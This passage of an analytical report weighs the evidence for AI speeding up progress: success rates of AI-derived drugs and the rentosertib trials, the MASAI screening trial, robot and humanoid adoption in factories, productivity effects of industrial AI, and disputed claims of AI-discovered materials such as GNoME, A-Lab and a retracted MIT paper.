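The Phase I success rate is high, but how high depends on which historical rate it is compared with. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, another review, gives historical success rates of 40–65% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. The FDA's rough figures, which AIAIAI.FYI quotes, are 70% and 33%. If the true Phase I rate for AI drugs were 70%, a group of 24 would have at least 21 successes about 4% of the time. In Phase II, ten drugs are far too few to tell whether AI drugs do much worse than others or nearly twice as well.

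*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate a molecule and how their bodies absorb and remove it. AI may be good at designing molecules that pass these tests. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease. If this is right, AI has improved the design of molecules more than the understanding of disease. This explanation fits the data, but there are so few drugs that several others would too.

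*IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports similar results from a more recent comparison. IQVIA, a company that supplies data and runs trials for drug makers, compared AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I. Roland calls this a substantial advantage but does not give the rate for the other programmes. Phase II success was about the same in both groups, and too few drugs had reached the end of Phase III to compare.

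IQVIA's method is better than comparing AI drugs with historical averages, because the two groups it compared faced similar conditions in the same years. Its researchers also checked that each programme had used AI. But Roland acknowledges that the group was fairly small and does not give its size, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 75%.

If AI raised Phase I success to 88% and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would rise from about 10% to between 12% and 22%, depending on which historical Phase I rate is correct. More drugs would reach patients, but each would take as long as before.

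Drug development as a whole has not become faster. Roland reports that total development times grew in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow enrolment, and companies waited longer between trials. Success rates across the industry did not change. These figures cover all drugs, most of which were developed with little use of AI, so AI may still be saving time in discovery. Any such savings have not yet outweighed delays elsewhere.

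### Why the counts may flatter AI

Companies choose which projects to attempt with AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises the view of Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI projects concern well-understood diseases and chemistry. Drugs from such projects are less likely to cause unexpected safety problems. Roland likewise finds that the largest group of programmes in IQVIA's analysis used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Repurposed drugs may have an even greater advantage in Phase I if people have taken them before.

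An easy target should also help in Phase II, at least if other drugs have already shown that acting on it benefits patients. If AI companies favour such targets but succeed only as often as everyone else, AI may be adding little at that stage, though the sample is too small to establish this.

The success rate also depends on how analysts count dropped programmes. A company may finish a Phase I trial without serious safety problems and then abandon the drug because a competitor has a better one or money has run out. An analyst might count that trial as a success because people tolerated the drug, or as a failure because the drug went no further. If three of Jayatunga and colleagues' 21 successes were reclassified as failures, the rate would fall from 88% to 75%.

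Companies also decide what to announce, and they have good reason to publicise a positive result quickly and to remove an unsuccessful drug from their website with little comment. Of the 75 compounds, 67 were still in trials in 2023, so the first results came from an unrepresentative minority, and later results could be better or worse. The companies in IQVIA's AI group may also have had more money or better scientists than those in the comparison group, which would raise their success rate whether or not AI helped.

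### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest example of a drug found with AI. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for unknown reasons. Half of patients die within three to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not stop it.

In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues describe how they used AI to choose the enzyme TNIK as a target and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. They went from starting the target search to having a candidate ready for final preclinical tests in about 18 months. They then tested the drug in a Phase I trial with 78 healthy volunteers. Phase I testing was complete 30 months after the search began, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase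 2a Trial*.

Insilico Medicine (2025) reports that it found 22 drug candidates between 2021 and 2024, taking an average of 12 to 18 months for each, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. It also reports that its chemists had to make and test only 60 to 200 molecules per project. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only the work done before the slowest part of development.

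In the Phase IIa trial, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking the drug. The main purpose was to test safety. AJMC reports the numbers of patients and adverse events (any medical problems during treatment, whatever their cause).

| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
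|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Any adverse event | 70.6% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). Chance could still explain the difference of 118.7 millilitres, because combining the two published intervals gives it a rough interval of −10 to 250. Patients on the highest dose reported some improvement in coughing, but the other data on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

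One patient may have had a large effect on the result. Insilico's first announcement, in November 2024, gave a decline of 62.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The published paper gave 20.3. Insilico Medicine's 2025 account describes an analysis that excluded one placebo patient whose lung capacity had differed by more than 600 millilitres between two measurements before treatment. Removing a patient with an apparent gain of about 650 millilitres would change the mean from −20.3 for 17 patients to −62.3 for 16. This probably explains the difference, although neither announcement gives this explanation. The drug's apparent advantage over placebo would then be about 161 millilitres without that patient and 119 with them.

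*Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or poor liver function. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease. Only 67% of patients on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. The investigators thought the drug caused few of the serious events and that those events occurred at similar rates across groups. With 17 or 18 patients in each group, the trial was too small to show whether the highest dose was more dangerous.

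These results justified a larger trial. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that doctors had given rentosertib to the first patient in Phase III. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks. Investigators will mainly measure how quickly lung capacity declines over the year, and will also record how long patients go before their disease gets worse. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III if all goes well, which is about twice as long as it took to find the drug.

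Even if Phase III succeeds, it would remain unclear how well the drug works in patients elsewhere, because every patient in Phase IIa lived in China and Phase III will also take place there. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes plans for a separate Phase IIa trial of 60 patients in the US.

Insilico Medicine also says that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from biological measurements. Nobody has yet shown that lowering these estimates with a drug makes people live longer.

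### Drugs that failed or that companies abandoned

Other AI drugs have already dropped out, for different reasons.

- Exscientia and its partner abandoned DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter trials, after Phase I. People had tolerated it well, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.
- Exscientia also stopped work on EXS-21546, a cancer drug. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to a competitor's data, which suggested that drugs of this type would have little effect.
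- BenevolentAI's drug for dermatitis, BEN-2293, failed in Phase IIa, and the company then cut its staff.
- Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit. It was an existing compound that the company had matched to a rare disease of blood vessels in the brain.
- Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in a Phase I trial.

The failures of BEN-2293 and REC-994 fit the view that AI cannot yet reliably predict which biological changes will help patients. EXS-21546 shows that a well-designed molecule can be worthless if its target is poor. SGR-2921 shows that computation does not guarantee safety either. Schrödinger's physics-based software helped produce both SGR-2921 and zasocitinib, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should count SGR-2921 as a failure.

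A few failures are weak evidence against AI, because most drugs fail in trials anyway. Even if companies doubled the usual success rate, eight out of ten drugs would still fail. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI drugs have so far advanced through trials at about the same rate as others, but that too few have finished to draw firm conclusions.

### A randomised test of AI in breast screening

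None of these drug trials tested AI itself. In the rentosertib trial, the investigators randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. Scientists were not randomly assigned to look for drugs with or without AI, so the trial cannot show whether scientists without AI would have found an equally good drug, or how much longer they would have taken.

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for routine breast screening to have their X-rays read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, software first estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the highest-risk X-rays, and one read the rest.

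Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, or about one extra cancer for every 700 women screened. With AI, they did 44% fewer readings, and they called back 1.5% of women for false alarms, compared with 1.4% without it.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always better. The team therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the team's goal of showing that AI screening was not appreciably worse, but it did not show that AI screening prevented interval cancers.

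These results are easier to attribute to AI than the success of any drug is. The women in the two groups were alike on average, attended the same screening programme over the same period and differed only in how radiologists read their X-rays. The team could not choose easier patients for the AI group or drop the women for whom AI failed. The trial also produced an answer within a few years, because it tested a change to an existing service rather than a new treatment.

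For the same reason, MASAI supports the mildest forecast, that AI makes existing work better or cheaper, but provides little evidence on whether AI can achieve a century of progress in biology in much less time. Its results may also depend on the software used and the skill of Swedish radiologists. Researchers would need to follow the women for many more years to find out whether screening with AI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

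## Robots and AI in factories so far

Binder's yearly doubling requires machines that can do all the work of making more machines. Four kinds of automation bear on how close industry is to that, and they have reached very different stages:

- Industrial robots repeat programmed motions, such as welding car bodies. Factories already use them in large numbers.
- General-purpose robots, including humanoids, are meant to learn new tasks without an engineer programming every motion. Most are still in trials.
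- A self-reproducing factory would make its own machines. Nobody has built one.
- AI software helps people plan production, predict breakdowns and inspect products. About a quarter of US plants used some by 2021.

### Industrial robots

About 5 million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, up 11%.

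Growth in the robot stock has been slowing slightly. At 9% a year, the stock would double in 8.0 years (ln 2 / ln 1.09), but the federation says it has more than doubled in the past seven years, and in May 2025 Forethought put the latest doubling at six.

The stock of robots grew by only about 410,000 in 2025, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. To double the stock in one year, factories would have to install about 5.2 million robots, almost nine times as many as they installed in 2025. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If factories keep retiring old robots at the present rate, the stock will reach about 7 million by the end of 2029, compared with 80 million if it doubled every year from 2025.

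The yearly doubling that Binder and Forethought forecast depends on AI that can replace human labour, so these figures are only a baseline for what happens without such AI.

Nearly all of the recent growth came from China, which installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before. The rest of the world installed about 247,000 in both 2024 and 2025. Installations rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany.

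Even highly automated countries employ many people in factories. South Korea has the highest robot density in the world, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every nine workers (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). The world average is 152, or about one for every 66.

Industrial robots are already fairly cheap. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that figure refers to the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000, close to the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a future humanoid. Factories also have to pay for grippers, safety barriers and programming. The main limitation of industrial robots is that each can do only the few tasks engineers have set it up for. If the price of the machine were the main obstacle, they would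 probably have spread further by now.

### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Humanoid robots are supposed to remove that limitation by working wherever people work. Sales are growing very fast from a low base, but analysts disagree about the numbers for 2025. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) gives the federation's count of about 7,000. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports about 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, and a Xinhua News Agency figure quoted in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) implies about 18,000. The federation counts only professional robots taller than 140 centimetres, which probably excludes Unitree's child-sized G1, one of the best-selling models.

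Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 vary as much. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000. China's share is 77.9% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and over 97% in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). All of these sources report that China makes most of the robots.

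Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. At that rate, yearly shipments double in about seven months, faster than Binder's economy does. But humanoid makers, like makers of solar panels and smartphones, draw on a far larger economy, so this growth is not evidence that robots can reproduce themselves. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), already looks too high. Counterpoint had counted about 38,000 by the end of September, so reaching 90,000 would require more shipments in the last quarter than in the first three combined.

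Few humanoids go to factories. The table applies Counterpoint's percentages to its total for the first half of 2026.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and producing training data | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance, for example in shops | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

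Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, compared with the roughly 300,000 industrial robots they install in the same time. Wheeled and other robots for moving goods also sell far better than humanoids, with 117,500 sold in 2025.

Some of the robots in factories do real production work. AgiBot, the largest maker, has groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer and the car-parts manufacturer Joyson, where they load and unload machines and do some assembly. UBTECH, which sells mainly to carmakers and electronics companies, expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 2,000 to 3,000. Other announcements describe tests, such as Galbot's trial in March on production lines at CATL, a battery maker.

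Western carmakers are still experimenting with humanoid robots. BMW has tried one from the US company Figure AI at its plant in South Carolina, where it placed metal parts in a fixture for welding. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that carmakers' pilots use "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". She also said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because research institutions bought them or companies used them to generate data for training AI. According to Omdia, Tesla and Figure AI shipped far fewer humanoids in 2025 than their Chinese rivals.

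Industrial use has also grown more slowly than Counterpoint expected. In August 2026 it predicted that more service and industrial pilots would turn into mass deployment in the second half of the year. By December, most of the growth had come from theme parks, shops and reception desks, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Ethan Qi of Counterpoint said that factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage and that he expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. A delay of a few months is weak evidence against a forecast about the 2030s, but it is a reason to be more skeptical of announcements that pilots will lead to mass deployment.

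Prices are already near the levels that the fast forecasts assume. AgiBot reported revenue of nearly $300 million for the first half of 2026, when it shipped 9,700 humanoids. The average price was about $31,000 if all of that revenue came from the robots, and probably lower because the company also has other income. However, many of the robots were small entertainment models, and a machine strong enough for factory work would normally cost more. Binder notes that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus, but no one can buy it at that price yet.

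### Speed, reliability and remote control

A cheap robot saves labour only if it works without much help. The federation says that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation, or remote control by a person. Teleoperation can let someone in a low-wage country do the job, but it doesn't reduce the amount of human work if each robot needs its own operator. Davidson and Hadshar's robot stage could not begin with robots that need this much help.

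Developers hope to replace the operator with an AI model. They record people steering robots through a task and train the model to produce similar movements from camera images. Many companies use vision-language-action models, which also take instructions in ordinary language. Counterpoint says these models are weak at learning physical rules, so developers are adding "world models", which predict what will happen next. According to Binder, robots controlled by trained models can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

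These results are impressive for machines that nobody programmed step by step, but a demonstration shows only that a robot can do a task. Factory managers also need to know how long the robot takes, how often it fails and who corrects the failures. Counterpoint's description of the new models gives no success rates. In Galbot's automated pharmacies, the stock keeps changing and the robots work around the clock, which IT之家 says exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss.

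An invented example shows how much reliability matters. Suppose a person does a task in one minute and a robot takes two. Running 20 hours a day, the robot attempts the task 600 times a day, and a person would need ten hours to do the same number. Each time the robot fails, somebody spends ten minutes clearing up. The table excludes production lost while the robot waits for help.

| Success rate | Failures per day | Human help per day | Robots one person can look after in an eight-hour shift |
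|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 10 hours | fewer than one |
| 99% | 6 | 1 hour | 8 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 6 minutes | 80 |

A robot that is 90% reliable saves no labour, because looking after it takes as long as doing the job by hand. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% lets one person look after ten times as many robots. Working at half the normal speed is a much smaller problem, since the robot can work longer hours.

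This also explains how progress could seem slow and then sudden. A robot whose reliability rose steadily from 80% to 95% would attract almost no orders, but a few more points could make it worth buying in large numbers. The low number of humanoids in factories today is therefore weak evidence about how many there will be in ten years. It is better evidence that the robots are not yet reliable enough or cost too much to train and maintain. The federation names these costs, unsettled safety standards and the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry, as reasons for slow adoption.

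### Factories that make their own machines

Even with reliable robots, an industrial explosion would require the whole system to be able to reproduce. In 1980 a NASA summer study examined how a factory on the Moon might build copies of itself from lunar soil. The engineers used the term "closure" for the share of parts that such a system can make for itself. The rest, such as complex electronics, would have to come from Earth.

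Suppose a factory weighs 1,000 tonnes and has 95% closure by weight, so each copy needs 50 tonnes of imported parts. Ten doublings would produce 1,023 new factories and require about 51,000 tonnes of imports. If suppliers on Earth can send only 50 tonnes a year, the system can add only one factory a year, however fast its machines work. Growth is then linear instead of exponential. Going from one factory to two takes a year, but going from four to eight takes four years. With 99% closure, the same imports would allow five new factories a year, but growth would still be linear. To keep doubling, the system must either make all its own parts or have suppliers that double their deliveries too.

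The share by weight can also be misleading, because a system could reach 99% closure while the missing 1% was harder to make than everything else. Computer chips, for example, might be a tiny fraction of a factory's weight, yet making them requires some of the most complex plants in the world.

The world economy already makes all its own parts, but people do much of the work. The important measure for the fast forecasts is therefore closure in labour, the share of the work of making machines that machines do. This work includes mining, chipmaking and power generation as well as robot assembly. Binder's calculation assumes that the share is 100%.

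A "lights-out" factory, which can run with nobody on the floor, shows how different the two measures are. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is the best-known example. At its plants near Mount Fuji, robots help to make other robots, and some of the machinery runs unattended for long periods. This sounds close to self-reproduction, but people still do a lot of the work:

- designing the robots and the production line
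- programming the machines and changing the set-up for new products
- maintaining equipment and dealing with faults that the machines cannot clear
- arranging supplies, sales and deliveries
- working for the suppliers of metal, electronics, electricity and buildings.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that assembly and machining make up 20% of the human hours needed to produce a robot, including hours worked at every supplier. Automating all of that work would let the same number of people produce only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many robots. The lights-out factory shows that machines can do a well-defined part of robot production without supervision. It is much weaker evidence that they can do the remaining work, which is more varied and spread across thousands of companies.

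The same comparison shows why humanoid robots matter to the fast forecasts. Engineers can automate a production line that makes the same part millions of times, but programming a machine for a repair that happens twice a year is rarely worthwhile. A robot that could learn such jobs quickly would raise closure in labour far more than another welding arm.

### What happened in US plants that adopted AI

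AI software has spread further in factories than general-purpose robots have. Manufacturers use it to predict machine failures, schedule production, forecast sales and find defects in photographs of finished products. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. They found that 22.8% used AI in 2021, and most of those used little of it. Larger plants and those that already had cloud computing were more likely to use it.

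In a companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to productivity. They combined that survey with official records on plants' output and inputs. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms, using data from 2012 to 2017, to compare each firm with its own past. They measured AI use with a single index based on survey answers about where a plant used AI and which technologies it had, such as machine vision.

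Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjustment for many other characteristics. This is a correlation, and struggling plants may have been more willing to try AI. The team therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether plants adopt AI but should affect their productivity only through adoption. The variable was based on whether a lack of AI skills had limited plants' use of AI.

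This method gave a productivity loss of about 44%, but McElheran and colleagues do not think a typical adopter lost that much. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on access to AI skills, not to digitally advanced companies that would have adopted it anyway. It is also valid only if a shortage of those skills affects productivity solely through AI use, which is hard to establish. The smaller estimate is a better guide to the typical loss, though the larger one suggests that some plants may have done much worse.

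A plausible cause of the losses is that an AI system controlling a production line may have to try many settings before it finds better ones. Some of those trials waste output, and other parts of the plant then have to adjust. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, invested more in robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their losses were explained by their giving up management practices that had worked well, such as regularly reviewing performance and tracing problems to their causes.

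Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, labour productivity grew by roughly 2% more between 2017 and 2021 for each additional standard deviation of AI use. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Economists call this pattern of early loss and later gain a "J-curve".

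The evidence for the later gain is weaker than it first appears. Firms that failed partly because of AI are missing from the later figures, which raises the average. The team did not know exactly when each plant adopted AI, and its performance data end in 2022, so it could not determine when gains began to exceed losses. The paper is still marked preliminary. Even if it is correct, a gain of about 2% is tiny compared with the tenfold rise in output that Davidson and Hadshar expect when AI directs human workers.

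National statistics show no jump in productivity either. Output per hour in US manufacturing grew very little during the 2010s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, even as robots became more common. But robots are too small a part of the sector to affect these figures much. US factories installed 38,500 robots in 2025, which at $31,000 each cost about $1.2 billion, while US manufacturing adds well over $2 trillion of value a year.

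Early losses fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how factories adopted electricity. If every plant must make a similar adjustment, AI will spread slowly even if it improves quickly.

People who expect fast growth can accept the same result, because an early loss can come from an investment that brings gains later. The AI in the study was also mostly prediction software from before ChatGPT, which people had to fit into their plants. Binder's forecast concerns AI that could do that work itself by redesigning the line, writing the new procedures and training the staff. The two sides disagree about whether such AI would shorten the adjustment from years to months, and data from 2021 cannot settle that question.

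The difference between old and young plants also fits both views. Young plants did better, perhaps because they had fewer established routines to disrupt, and an industrial explosion would consist mostly of new plants. But the average plant in the survey was 29 years old. Until companies build many new ones, most production will come from older plants, where AI has been hardest to use.

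## Claims that AI has discovered new materials

Better materials would help both industry and energy. A safer electrolyte would improve batteries, for example, and a strong magnet without rare-earth metals would make electric motors less dependent on a few suppliers. Binder's yearly doubling needs no such inventions, but forecasts that AI will speed up science do. Announcements about AI and materials often treat four different achievements as one:

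- A computer predicts that a crystal structure is stable.
- A laboratory makes the compound and confirms its structure.
- The compound turns out to be both new and useful.
- A factory makes it in quantity, at a price customers will pay.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of automated experiments, recommends that researchers state whether they are reporting a design, a material they made, a property they measured or a claim they confirmed. Many disputes about AI and materials arose because people had not done this.

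### How a computer predicts that a crystal is stable

A compound is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Researchers estimate the energies with density functional theory, a method of calculating how electrons behave in a solid. They compare the candidate's energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of other compounds that contains the same elements in the same proportions. If the best mixture has an energy of −150 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, a candidate at −160 meV would be stable, while one at −140 meV would tend to break up into the mixture. Researchers call the boundary formed by the lowest-energy mixtures the convex hull.

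The prediction can fail if the list of competing compounds is incomplete. It also assumes a temperature of absolute zero, whereas laboratories make most of these compounds at high temperatures, where atoms tend to mix. If two elements in equal amounts share the same positions in a crystal at random, the mixing lowers the free energy per mixed atom by

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. Roughly speaking, an ordered crystal survives at that temperature only if keeping the two elements apart saves more energy than this. For chemically similar elements it usually saves much less.

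### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration). The system proposes crystal structures, estimates their energies with neural networks and checks promising ones with density functional theory. Its developers then use the results to train the networks further. GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the previous convex hull. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) describes about 380,000 of them as highly stable. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) calls all 2.2 million "new stable inorganic materials", presenting predictions as discoveries.

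In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri compared some of the predictions with known crystals. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

Their main objection is that some predicted crystals are too ordered. One prediction puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, but the two metals are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. The mixed version would have the same structure as a known compound. The same kind of error appears in statistics for the whole database. False ordering makes crystals less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, about a third of all entries, lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for about 1% of known crystals.

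Other entries were impractical. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny amounts, and 23,529 compounds of three other highly radioactive elements. Together they make up about 11% of the 384,870 entries. The GNoME paper suggested few uses for its compounds, all as lithium conductors for batteries. Many of the compounds it proposed for this contained elements such as tellurium and iodine. Such compounds let lithium move easily but tend to break down at battery voltages.

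The two chemists also picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with a closely related structure for every one. Even if 26% of the database had no such relative, a random sample of ten would have about a 5% chance of including none of these exceptions. A compound with a familiar structure can also contain a new combination of elements, which may make it useful. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that the overall compositions are credible and expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, though they had not found one.

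The review *From prediction to realization* reports that AI has predicted millions of structures to be stable, but that laboratories have made only several hundred of them. Nobody has tried to make most of these structures, so the ratio doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

### A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, tested whether robots could make predicted compounds. Software chose a recipe from the literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The robots measured each product by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. If the software did not identify the target in the pattern, it changed the recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in November 2023 that the laboratory had made 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days.

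The robots worked, but chemists doubted that they had made new materials. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data for the 41 compounds and two more that people had helped to make. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in which elements shared positions at random, and most of the rest had been reported before.

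The weak point was the automated reading of the X-ray patterns. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until the pattern calculated from it matches the measured one. A good match does not prove the model is right, because a known compound or a mixture of known compounds may match equally well. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new compound must first rule out the known ones that could have formed.

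The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in *Author Correction*. They withdrew one compound that their training data had included by mistake and re-examined the patterns for the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science.

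The correction did not resolve the whole dispute, because the team still counts a partly disordered version of a target compound as a success. That may be a reasonable standard for testing whether robots can make a powder close to a specified compound. But the critics' standard is better for judging discovery, because the disordered version may already be known.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool that an unnamed US company had supposedly given to 1,018 materials scientists. According to the paper, the tool raised the number of materials discovered by 44%, patents by 39% and product prototypes by 17%. If true, this would have been strong evidence, because the paper described a randomised trial that followed inventions part of the way towards products. Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's economic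 effect is very low, and his colleague David Autor both praised it.

MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record*. The university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT did not publish its investigation, citing student privacy.

Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the first challenge came from the computer scientist Charles Elkan, who wrote to the two professors in January 2025. He thought the tool was too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it, and wondered why any company would keep such a success secret. Later that month the glass maker Corning filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Corning and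 3M, the only two US companies Elkan thought large enough to have run the experiment, both told the Wall Street Journal that they had not run it or given Toner-Rodgers data. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

Earlier drafts of the paper were also inconsistent. The reported number of research teams fell from 421 to 221 within five months, and the reported share of ideas generated by AI fell from over three-quarters to 57%. After MIT's announcement, a materials scientist listed further warning signs in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. For example, the company's researchers were spread across fields that few firms combine, such as biomaterials and metal alloys, and the paper used a single measure of novelty for very different kinds of material.

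Checking the statistics alone would probably not have exposed the problem, because the published results were unusually clean. Somebody had to ask whether the company and the data existed. Forecasters can no longer cite the paper's 44% figure as evidence that AI helps industrial scientists, though discrediting the paper does not show that AI fails to help them.

### A laboratory test of database predictions

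In a November 2026 experiment, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues used the stricter standard that A-Lab's critics had asked for (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). They chose 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap, and compared the X-ray patterns with both ordered and disordered models.

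| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A solid in which elements shared positions at random | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

The team found that three of the eight successes in the first two rows had been reported before. Only three of the 34 (9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 24%) met its strictest standard for a new material, an ordered compound with a composition nobody had reported. The true number may be slightly higher, because X-rays could not distinguish order from disorder in three of the samples. Iron and cobalt, for example, scatter X-rays almost identically. Some of the failures might also form by a slower method.

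Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. Other groups' success rates have varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of its 15 sulphides and selenides. A third team made seven of its 16 targets, but six of those seven were already known.

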